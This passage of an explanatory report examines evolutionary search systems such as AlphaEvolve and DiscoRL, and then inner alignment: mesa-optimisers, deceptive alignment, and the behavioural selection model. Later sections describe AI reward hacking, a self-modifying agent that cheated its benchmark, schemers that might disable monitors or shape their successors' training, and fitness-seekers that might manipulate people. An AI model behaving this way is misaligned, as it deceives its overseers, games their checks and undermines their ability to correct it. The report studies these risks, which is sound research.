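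The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, and then refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over time. Researchers could read the winning programs line by line and explain most of what they found, because they recognised it. One exception was that, on tasks with ten classes of image, the search tended to calculate the size of each learning step from the average of the network's weights. The researchers confirmed that this preference was not due to chance, but did not know why it arose.

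Blind changes have achieved much more in the weights of neural networks, where a small change rarely breaks anything. Qiu and colleagues describe their 2025 experiment as the first successful use of evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights, without first reducing how many numbers the search must adjust. They argue that the method is a real alternative to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training with rewards that developers ordinarily use at this stage. But the fine-tuned model is no easier to understand than the original. Developers can read each weight only as a number, and the procedure does not record a reason for any change.

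### Changes that a language model proposes

A more recent kind of search replaces the blind mutation with a language model. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present as a system for improving programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, the code that gives each version its score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

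1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. It puts these and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. It applies the model's edit to the parent and runs the evaluator on the result.
4. It stores promising results in the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) puts "mutates" in quotation marks when it describes the language model's role. The quotation marks are justified because the model's changes draw on human knowledge. In one of the white paper's examples, the model is asked to improve an image classifier and replaces the training method Adam with a variant, AdamW, with the comment that it is "generally a better choice". The model learned this from text that people wrote, not from anything in the run. A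 blind mutation contains no such knowledge, so selection has to discover everything by trial.

The amount of search required differs greatly between systems. Yampolskiy's example of blind program evolution needed 5,700 generations to print "hi". AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from its language models for a hard research problem, and FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, needed millions. With so few candidates, AlphaEvolve's developers can use around 100 hours of computing to test each one. Selection still matters. When Novikov and colleagues kept giving the model the same starting program instead of its own earlier successes, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Results on the matrix problem described below were also worse when only a small language model proposed the changes.

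One product is short enough to understand almost completely. Google's data centres have to assign each incoming job to a machine, and a bad assignment can fill a machine's processors while leaving memory that no other job can use. AlphaEvolve varied the function that ranks the available machines, and the evaluator scored each version in a simulator with records of past workloads. The winning function was:

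score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, c is 0.5 and m is 0.1, so the score falls to −5.8. The difference comes from the two ratios, which add up to 2 when the shares are equal and to more when they are not. As a result, the function steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave much of the other unused.

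The first two terms are harder to explain. They give higher scores to machines on which the job would take up little of what is free, so a machine with 40 processors and 80 gigabytes free scores −2.1, higher than both of the others. An engineer cannot tell from the formula why this suits Google's particular mix of jobs. Anyone can calculate how the function will rank two machines, but Google's engineers had to test it on workloads not used in the search to find out how it would affect a whole fleet. After they deployed it, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly for its better performance and partly because code is easier to interpret, debug and predict.

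AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the previous record for a method of this kind was 49, from an algorithm that Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve started with a standard gradient-based search program and, through 15 mutations, produced one that found the new procedure. The new lines of code have English comments, such as one saying that added noise should help with exploration. A language model wrote these comments along with the code, and they are only its guesses about what the lines do. Anyone can verify the procedure without relying on the comments, by multiplying it out to confirm that it is right for every pair of matrices. This check doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough, or whether 47 would be.

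Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, often by a small margin. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions. The previous record was 592.

### The systems that followed

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company was routinely using the system to design its next generation of AI chips. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the silicon. According to the company's own figures, AlphaEvolve also produced quantum circuits that make a tenth as many errors as earlier ones. The company also reports that AlphaEvolve raised the share of power-grid problems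 for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

The counterintuitive circuit resembles Thompson's, but digital engineers use clocks and fixed voltage rules, which Thompson gave up. These keep most physical details from affecting the result, so engineers can check what a digital circuit computes even when they find its design strange. Novikov and colleagues required an earlier change to a Google chip to pass such checks, and the chip's designers also confirmed that it was correct.

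Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on Google's own models. It still needs people who know a great deal about what counts as a solution, though they may not know how the winning program will work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns computing on encrypted data, the work also starts with an expert's instructions, example code and an evaluator.

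The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the agent itself. It is a self-evolving agent, meaning one that changes its own memory, tools, code or weights in response to experience. Its language model stays fixed, and the agent edits the surrounding code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The system keeps an archive of versions, has one of them write a modified copy of itself, and scores the copy by the share of programming tasks it solves. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

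A programmer can read the changes and see why they might help. Some gave the agent better tools for viewing and editing files, and others had it keep a record of failed attempts. Researchers also caught a version that had raised its score by cheating, because they could read what it had changed. But the code accounts for only part of what the agent does. It calls a language model with billions of weights to make every decision, and reading the code doesn't show how the model makes them.

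### How much of the gain comes from the search

Developers cannot tell from a rising score whether a search has invented something or just adjusted what the language model already knew. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). They recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, half a dozen in mathematics and the rest from programming contests. They then had a language model classify every edit. The most common kind of edit changed numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's basic approach were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

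Edits that brought in an outside software library were the most likely to help, raising the odds of an improvement about 3.6 times. If this result holds, the most useful mutation was to fetch code that people had written. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only 104 such edits, and this was the one category where the model's labels did not agree well with a human checker's.

In a second test, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard statistical method to adjust only the numbers in them, with just 24 trials per program. The tuned program was at least as good as the best program from the whole 100-step run in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. In one geometry problem, the run had ended with a score of 0.521, while the tuned program reached 0.886. The later steps of these runs were mostly an inefficient way of tuning the numbers.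 The runs also wasted effort by repeating discarded work, since about 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had already deleted.

They also took 36 prompts that had led to a new best score and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the score. Much of the improvement was therefore available from the model and the prompt, though the prompt included programs that earlier selection had kept. These runs were all short, and AlphaEvolve's are larger, so its best results may owe more to selection.

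Readable code did not make the results predictable, and scores on the visible tests did not show which programs would fail on hidden ones. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs for the contest problems on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that they had improved on the visible tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve improved its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

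### Whether people will write AGI's learning algorithm

All of these searches started from something that people had designed. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected this to remain true of AGI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he writes that an outer algorithm might do the main design work on an inner one, or the inner one might be an AGI without the outer one still running, but probably not both. He prefers to compare the engineers to evolution, their code to a genome, and training to everything a person learns in a lifetime.

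Byrnes's main argument is that each candidate would take too long to score. An inner algorithm that learns about the world from scratch has to run for a long time before anyone can judge it. Children take years to learn, and Byrnes guesses that early versions of an AGI would need at least weeks or months. At a month per round, ten years would allow 120 rounds, compared with 5,000 for Thompson's circuit. Programmers wouldn't just wait for each score. They would look at what went wrong, form a theory and change the code, which is ordinary engineering. The 120 scores would provide enough information to tune a design that people had already worked out, but not enough to design an unfamiliar one.

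He adds that the product of a blind search would run slowly. A network mostly multiplies matrices, so if it needed a memory or a way to sort lists, the search would have to build them out of matrix multiplications, which might be many orders of magnitude slower than using the chip's own operations. One reply is that developers can choose an architecture that suits their hardware, and would then lose less than a factor of ten in speed. Another is that a search can vary code instead of weights, as AlphaEvolve does, so that its products can use the chip's operations directly. AlphaEvolve made one of the routines used to train Google's models 23% faster than the experts' version, and another, which a compiler had already optimised, 32% faster. These are small components with exact specifications, so the results weaken his argument about speed but don't show that a search could produce a whole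 mind that runs efficiently.

Critics appealed to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods built on human knowledge. The same year, the AI researcher Jeff Clune went further in *AI-GAs* (AI-generating algorithms), proposing that search should find the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments, since people might take far too long to discover all the pieces by hand. Byrnes reads Sutton more narrowly. People wrote the learning and search algorithms that win in Sutton's examples, so Byrnes takes the lesson to be that people should stop writing down facts about chess but can still write learning algorithms. This is a fair reading of the examples, but they don't rule out Clune's extension.

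In 2021, Byrnes also claimed that people had invented all the known learning algorithms. He allowed that there might be exceptions, but said that none had led to state-of-the-art results. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had already reported a learning rule found automatically in toy environments. The rule also worked on Atari video games, though its performance there was only "non-trivial".

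That changed in 2025, when *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*) presented a stronger rule, DiscoRL. A reinforcement-learning rule determines how an agent changes its behaviour and predictions after each stretch of experience. DiscoRL is a neural network that takes in an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for updating its behaviour and predictions. The researchers did not specify what some of the predictions should be about. An outer procedure adjusted the network's weights so that a population of agents following the rule would earn more reward across many environments. This outer procedure was a search that used gradients rather than mutation.

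The version of the rule discovered on 57 Atari games outperformed every existing rule on that benchmark, with a score of 13.86, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. The rule also worked on benchmarks not used in its discovery, including the dungeon game NetHack, and a version discovered on 103 environments was stronger still. Finding the best rule took only about 600 million steps of play in each game, the equivalent of three ordinary training runs.

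Oh and colleagues then had to study the rule to learn how it worked. They found that the predictions, whose meaning they had left unspecified, anticipated large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. This partly explains a rule that nobody had designed. The tests on new games give some evidence of how the rule behaves more widely, but nobody can work out from its weights how it will behave in a new environment.

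DiscoRL refutes the claim that automated search has produced no leading learning algorithm. It also weakens the argument from time, because the outer procedure could adjust the rule many times while the agents were still learning. Each adjustment used a slope for every weight instead of a single score. But Atari games are short and take little compute to run, and nobody has shown that the method works for learners that need months of training. People also chose the networks, the gradient method and the kinds of output the rule could use. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, another DeepMind project, used AlphaEvolve to find new algorithms for games with hidden information. The best known is a variant of regret minimisation, a method that people invented. Byrnes expected searches to make improvements within a framework designed by people, but he had in mind a few settings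 that people could read and understand, and DiscoRL goes well beyond that.

Language models are a harder case for Byrnes. Given a few examples in a prompt, a model can pick up a new task without any change to its weights, and gradient descent produced this ability without anyone designing it. Byrnes did not count it in 2021 because he thought GPT-3 could not keep extending its knowledge without further training, and that a real AGI would have to go on learning while in use. If models with fixed weights turn out to be enough for AGI, it will have come by the route he thought unlikely, with gradient descent as the outer search.

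The results since then support Clune's programme less than they seem to, because the strongest evolutionary systems start with a language model trained on human text. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to create, is one of them. For now, people write the top-level learning algorithms, and automated search improves some of them and fills in the rest of the system.

### Whether evolved systems are harder to understand than trained ones

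Opacity depends more on what a search varies than on whether it uses mutation or gradients.

| Product | What the search varied | Can people explain it? | Can people predict it in new conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone circuit | settings of a physical chip | no | only by measuring it |
| AutoML-Zero's programs | short sequences of instructions | mostly | by testing |
| Data-centre function | a few lines of code | mostly | its rankings exactly, its effect on a fleet by testing |
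| 48-step multiplication | a program that searches for procedures | partly | yes, for every input |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | code around a fixed language model | the code, but not the model | by testing |
| DiscoRL | weights of a learning rule | partly | by testing |
| Language models tuned by evolution strategies | all the weights | very little | by testing |

A four-term function found by evolutionary search is far easier to explain than a network trained by gradient descent. But when evolution and gradient descent both adjust the weights of the same architecture, they produce the same kind of object. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the two kinds of update converge in very large networks, so there is no strong reason to expect evolved weights to be much harder to interpret, although few people have checked.

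Code from a blind search can still be harder to read than code from a language model. Mutations leave behind instructions that do nothing, and selection removes them only if they lower the score. A language model imitates human programmers, so its code has sensible names and familiar structure. This helps people follow the code, but it also makes them more likely to trust it without checking.

To understand weights, developers depend on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. One of its basic methods, which Thompson also used, is to switch off a part and see what changes. A basic difficulty is that the effect of a single part can be too small to detect. When Thompson's program disabled some cells in a corner of his circuit one at a time, it could not detect the loss, but the damage was obvious once it had disabled them all. A network with billions of weights can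 contain far more of these small contributions.

Researchers can nevertheless explain some of what language models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools, so the researchers could not have learned how it actually added the numbers by asking it.

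This explains a mechanism that nobody designed, which is more than Thompson managed with a hundred cells, but it covers only a small part of the model. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Knowing how a model handles one prompt also doesn't let developers predict what it will do with a very different one.

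These tools work on the finished weights, so developers can use them whichever kind of search produced the network. A developer who wants a system that people can explain would gain more by having the search write short programs than by switching between gradients and mutation. Search can find short programs for scheduling jobs or multiplying matrices, but nobody has found one that can hold a conversation or write software. The systems that can do these things keep most of what they have learned in their weights.

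## Why a system may not want what it was selected for

A developer can end up with the wrong system because the score doesn't measure what the developer wants. The cleaning robot described earlier earned a point for each door it opened, so the search could settle on a robot that opens all eight doors and cleans nothing. But even with the right score, a developer can get a system with a different internal goal that happened to earn good scores during the search. Suppose the developer replaces the door sensors with an instrument that measures cleaning perfectly. A robot whose goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible will score very well. If it later gets the chance to scatter the dust again, it will, so that it can sweep the same floor twice.

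The sweeping robot example comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls the problem of matching the score to the designer's purpose outer alignment, and the problem of matching the system's internal goal to the score inner alignment. A better score would fix the robot that only opens doors, but the sweeping robot's score was already right, so its developer has to change the conditions in which the candidates compete or find out what is going on inside them.

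### Searches that find other searches

Hubinger and colleagues call the procedure that selects a system the base optimiser. Gradient descent is the usual example, and a genetic algorithm is another. Sometimes the selected system is also an optimiser. It searches through possible plans or actions for those that do best by an objective represented inside it, which is its internal goal. Such a system is called a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

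Many products of a search have no internal goal in this sense. People optimised the bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do it. A program can play noughts and crosses perfectly by following a few rules, without planning anything. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works inside. Two systems may behave identically even though only one is an optimiser, so it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is one.

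The standard example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and the doors in all the training mazes happen to be red. After training, someone puts it in a maze with a blue door and a red box.

| Internal goal | Score in a training maze | Score in the new maze |
|---|---|---|
| reach a door | 1 | 1 |
| reach something red | 1 | 0 |

Over 10,000 training mazes, an agent with either goal earns 10,000 points, so selection on this score can't favour one goal over the other, however long it runs. In the new maze, the agent that pursues red things finds its way as well as before, but to the wrong object.

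The developer can add blue doors to the training mazes, which rules out "reach something red" but not "reach something with a handle" or many other goals. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a case in which the training environment contains the missing information but selection can't use it. Pressing a button lights a lamp ten seconds later, and the score depends on the lamp. An observer could tell from the delay that the lamp earns the points. But an agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants light will both press the button as often as they can, so selection, which acts only on behavior, can't favor one over the other.

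### How many bits selection supplies

The maze shows that selection can leave a goal undetermined. Selection can also supply only a limited amount of information, which biologists measure in bits. One bit halves a set of possibilities, so picking the best candidate out of 100 supplies log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If a program keeps the best 1% in every generation, 1,000 generations supply at most about 6,600 bits by this count, enough to store some 800 characters of ordinary text.

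*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, applies this kind of calculation to nature. In its example, parents have 16 children and 2 survive to reproduce, which is one in eight, or 3 bits. Yudkowsky puts the figure for mammals at around 1 bit per generation. Robert Worden's estimate in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) was lower. His 2022 postscript to the paper describes it as "typically a small fraction of a bit per generation".

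As a general ceiling, 6.6 bits is too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of different outcomes away from what chance would produce. They start with the cost of selection each time the process picks a parent:

C = sum over all genotypes of x × w × log₂(w)

Here x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its fitness divided by the average. If the best 1% have all the offspring, their relative fitness is 100 and everyone else's is 0, so C = 0.01 × 100 × log₂(100), which is again 6.6 bits. But a generation involves many such picks. Hledík and colleagues prove that a population of N individuals, each with k parents, can gain up to kN × C bits per generation. With 10,000 candidates and one parent each, the maximum is about 66,000 bits.

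A real search usually gains much less than this. Suppose only one candidate in 100 carries a useful variant, and selection makes it the parent of the whole next generation. All 100 picks are then the same, and the gain is 6.6 bits. This is why older calculations, which assumed that selection always succeeds, arrived at such strict limits. Weak selection spread over many small differences gains far more information from the same number of candidates. Very strong selection also uses up the variety that later generations need, in genetic algorithms as much as in farm animals.

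Even at the generous upper limit of 66,000 bits per generation, selection supplies only about 66 million bits over 1,000 generations, while a modern network with ten billion 16-bit weights holds 160 billion. Selection on that scale can't have set most of the weights individually. The rest of what the network contains must come from its starting weights, its architecture, chance, and anything the candidates learn for themselves.

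The bound does not limit how capable the product can be, because a short set of instructions can build something that learns a great deal. Yudkowsky used his rate to argue that the human genome can hold at most about 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, computer simulations did not support the argument. The bound also does not show that selection must get the goal wrong. If a system already has the concept of a door, making doors its goal might take only a few bits. But in the maze, the score provides no bits of information about whether the goal should be doors or red things, however large the population is.

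### Why a search might favour planners with the wrong goals

A search that supplies a limited number of bits can use them to select good habits for each situation, or to select a system that works out what to do in each situation as it arises. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a toy model. P is the total number of bits the search supplies, N is the number of situations that each need different behaviour, x is the number of bits the system's own planning adds in each situation, and f(x) is the number of bits the search needs to build a planner that good.

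bits applied per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a planner that contributes 20 bits in each situation uses 600 of them. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits in each, while a planner plus habits provides 400 / 10 + 20 = 60, so the search does better without the planner. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide 1 bit in each, while a planner plus habits provides 20.4. The more varied the tasks, the more a search gains by producing a planner, and a general intelligence would face about the widest range of tasks possible.

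A system that plans needs a goal, and a proxy for what it was selected for may score well while taking less computation to pursue and less information to specify. If evolution had made people care only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain produces nearly the same behaviour with almost no thought. Specifying the goal of spreading genes would also have taken more genetic information, because early humans could not observe DNA and would have needed an inborn idea of it. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that a search would usually reach proxies first, because understanding what the proxies lead to can improve a system's score only once the system can pursue them.

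These arguments are theoretical, and they imply that a single selection pressure can have opposing effects. A penalty on slow systems, for example, should discourage planning, but it also makes any planner that does appear more likely to use a proxy that is quick to compute. Hubinger and colleagues did not test these arguments, and wrote that the conditions under which mesa-optimisers arise were very poorly understood.

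A proxy may fail visibly when conditions change, and then further selection can correct it. Deceptive alignment is harder to correct. A deceptively aligned system has learned what the score rewards and pursues it as a means to some other goal. For example, a maze agent might want red things and also understand that developers keep only the agents that reach doors. As long as it expects selection to continue, it will go to every door, including blue ones, so that it survives to pursue red things later. Adding blue doors to the training mazes would catch an agent that merely confuses doors with red things, but not this one. The deceptive agent would have to be much more sophisticated. It would need to be able to plan, have a goal that extends past the end of training, and know something about how its makers choose. Hubinger and colleagues did not see anything this dangerous in the systems of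 2019.

### The argument from human evolution

Humans are the main evidence that selection can produce a capable planner with goals of its own. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave humans any motive other than genetic fitness, when human brains can grasp how traits lead to reproduction. Part of his answer was that a mind able to reason that far ahead is hard to build, and evolution had to produce working animals long before one existed.

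He and Nate Soares made the point central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" uses evolution as a warning to anyone who expects that selecting for friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. The argument has five steps:

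1. Natural selection favoured genes by one criterion, their success at being passed on.
2. The people it produced want other things, such as food, sex and status, which used to lead to surviving children.
3. When technology let people have these things without the children, many took them, most obviously through contraception.
4. AI training also selects systems by their results and does not write their goals directly.
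5. So an AI selected for helpful behaviour may want something that only accompanied helpfulness in training, and may abandon helpfulness once it has better ways to get what it wants.

Soares illustrated the third step with food on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but now it leads people to eat Oreos and Doritos. The foods people wanted differed little from the foods that kept them healthy until technology made the difference large.

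On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares's *A lot of people want kids* answers the objection that many people do want children. They write that people have so far taken every bargain technology offered that gave up genetic fitness for something else they wanted, and might one day trade away their genomes for longer and healthier lives. They expect that an AI that cared about kindness the way people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent the equivalent of birth control for kindness, and pursue something that no human would recognise as kindness.

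The first two steps are fairly secure. The argument needs only a criterion that decided which genes persisted and people whose goals differ from that criterion. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* rejects even the vocabulary, writing that we can never be misaligned with natural selection because "it's just what's happening". Evolution does have no purposes, but the argument doesn't require any. The human case can't illustrate a badly chosen score, however, because nobody chose one.

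### Whether humans are a failure or a success

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from human evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. If evolution's score is the number of copies of human genes, he writes, then humans have scored more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape. The score rose sharply as human intelligence grew, even though that growth was the kind of sudden gain in ability that is supposed to break the link between a system's goals and its score.

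He adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. Some people, such as the old nobility with its talk of bloodlines, do consciously pursue something close to genetic fitness. If the other motives that lead people to reproduce had begun to fail, genes for this one would have spread.

The main reply in the comments is that Cannell uses the wrong criterion, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. One commenter imagines a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than others, though each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carriers always have 2% more children than non-carriers, and that everyone's average falls by 10% by the time the gene is universal. Carriers are ahead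 at every stage, so the gene takes over. The population then multiplies by 1.02 × 0.9, or about 0.92, each generation, and shrinks towards extinction. By this relative standard, people plainly do not maximise their fitness, since many could have more children and choose not to.

Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species, which is why organisms have defences against genes that spread at their hosts' expense. He adds that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure, so the exact definition doesn't matter. The commenter objects that Cannell is picking out an extreme result of a search and then declaring that the search was for that result all along.

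The commenter has the better argument about the definition, since most selection happens between rival genes within a species. But a weaker version of Cannell's point still holds, which is that having different goals does not have to make the score collapse quickly. People have pursued goals other than reproduction while their abilities increased enormously, and the population kept growing for most of that time.

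His evidence for anything stronger is weak. No other species is known to have developed advanced technology, so we can't infer from the lack of ruins how often such species fail. Humans are the only case we have, and our outcome isn't settled. Cannell notes that people used forms of contraception at least 5,000 years ago, but cheap and reliable methods are only decades old. Another commenter gives the world's fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, just above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, with many developed countries well below 2.1. That commenter expects selection to correct the trend by favouring people who want children. It might do so over many generations, if culture doesn't change faster than genes. A developer whose system is already running in the world may not have that long to correct it.

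### Whether AI training is anything like evolution

Quintin Pope disputes the fourth step, the comparison with AI training. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope 2023) replies to Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities would suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour failed to keep up, as supposedly happened with humans. Pope thinks that the leap in human abilities and the failure of human behaviour to keep up both have a cause that AI developers would never reproduce.

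Evolution selects genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. When the animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Human culture let people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. So the leap in human abilities came from passing on some of the vast learning that used to be lost with each generation. AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run, so they have no such lost learning to recover.

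Pope argues that the same structure explains the mismatch in goals. In his view, people learn their values from their own rewards and experiences rather than inheriting them fully formed, so a hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are two separate "training runs" in different environments. He says human evolution is therefore not an example of a single system that behaves well in training and badly in use, although it is usually described that way. Reproducing what did happen, which he compares to fitting landmines as hubcaps, would require a developer to build an inner learner whose rewards make no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer search, and never intervene while it learns.

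One answer to the point about training runs is that the genome also builds the reward system, which barely changed between the savanna and the city. The reward system is therefore still a product of selection operating in new conditions. For example, evolution selected a liking for sweetness in one environment, and the same liking now operates in another, with results that selection never tested. Pope could reply that a language model has no equivalent, because its training acts directly on the weights that produce its behaviour. This difference makes the comparison much looser.

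Pope's list of mistakes, however, closely describes what a developer would do when evolving learners from scratch. The outer search would select the design of a learner, and each candidate would learn for a long time before being scored and then discarded. Pope notes that in existing experiments with two levels of learning, the imbalance between the levels is nowhere near as large as in evolution. DiscoRL fits this, since its outer procedure adjusted the learning rule while the agents were still learning. Byrnes considers the full-scale version an unlikely route to AGI. If anyone tried it, the human case would be a much better guide to the resulting system than it is to language models.

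Hubinger and colleagues made only a modest claim for the analogy, calling it evocative and "to some extent, an existence proof". That claim is sound, because selection by results produced at least one kind of capable planner whose goals differed from the criterion of selection and that eventually acted against that criterion. But one case can't show how often this happens or how far the goals diverge, and it is a poor basis for predicting that AI trained to be kind will end up with a pointless imitation of kindness. A developer can also do several things that evolution could not, such as changing the environment to separate two goals that have always gone together.

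### Several motives for the same behaviour

More recent work starts with how developers train AI systems. In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way of predicting an AI's motives from the process that selected them. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the method, which starts with "cognitive patterns", the bits of thinking inside an AI that drive its behaviour. For each pattern, one traces how the actions it causes earn reward, and how that reward affects whether the pattern still has influence once developers put the AI to use. Under the model, the most likely patterns are those whose actions do most to keep them in place.

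This leads to three main predictions:

- Fitness-seekers want the reward, or want to be selected, for its own sake.
- Schemers want power over the long term for some further purpose, and seek selection in order to get it. This is deceptive alignment under another name.
- Kludges have a collection of separate aims that together happened to score well, such as pleasing the user and making tests pass.

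An AI that is learning to program might be able to pass a test by writing the expected answers into its code. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. A fitness-seeker would do it for the reward and a schemer would do it to reach deployment, while a kludge might do it just because it had come to like making tests pass. All three behave the same way in training, so the score can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish doors from red things.

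Schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges would behave differently in use. A schemer might disable the systems that monitor it or influence how developers train its successors. A capable fitness-seeker might find new ways to secure its reward, including by manipulating people. A kludge is less likely to act so ambitiously, because its aims suit the training tasks and little else. People who see an AI cheat on tests may therefore not know which kind of system it is.

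The fitness-seeker is an exception to the usual warning that you don't get what you select for, since it wants exactly what selection rewarded. It may still be dangerous, because reward was never the designer's purpose. Inner alignment, which means getting a system to want what it was trained or selected for, doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing.

The model is a framework for reasoning, and its predictions still need testing. According to the later post, it is quite predictive in the short to medium term but omits the AI's own reflection, which may be the largest influence on the AI's motives. It also omits culture, which shaped much of what humans want. The post predicts that culture will matter for AIs too once they have better memory and can communicate with one another, so their motives may keep changing after training ends.

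### When cheating on tests leads to other bad behaviour

Anthropic published experimental evidence on this question in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a language model went through ordinary pre-training and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where it could earn reward by hacking the tasks instead of solving them. Models that discovered the hacks later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, although nobody had rewarded that misbehaviour.

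A kludge that had learned only to cheat on coding tests would not do this. One explanation is that a model trained on human writing has already learned what kind of character cheats and what else that character does. Rewarding the cheating would strengthen the whole character, because that takes a smaller change to the model than building a separate habit for tests. This would also fit the information bound, because the few bits that the reward supplies would only have to select among dispositions the model had already learned from text.

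This explanation suggests a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking the tests is allowed or even wanted. The model still hacks them, but because it is now following instructions, the reward should no longer strengthen a disposition to break rules. Anthropic reported that this reduced the wider misbehaviour.

The independent evidence is weaker. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran their own version of Anthropic's experiment outside its production environments and released their code. A reader of their post pointed out that misalignment rates were low on every evaluation except Frame Colleague, and that the prompt asking the model to hack had produced the highest average misalignment, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's result. The reply under the post agreed that low rates and wide error bars made it hard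 to conclude much about the method. Inoculation prompting worked in Anthropic's setting, but there is not yet enough evidence to rely on it elsewhere.

### From gradient training to evolution

Both experiments used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a single model using gradients, so how far each result applies to evolutionary search depends on what caused it. The maze problem applies fully, because it arises when the score depends only on behaviour, as it also does in a search that mutates candidates and keeps the best.

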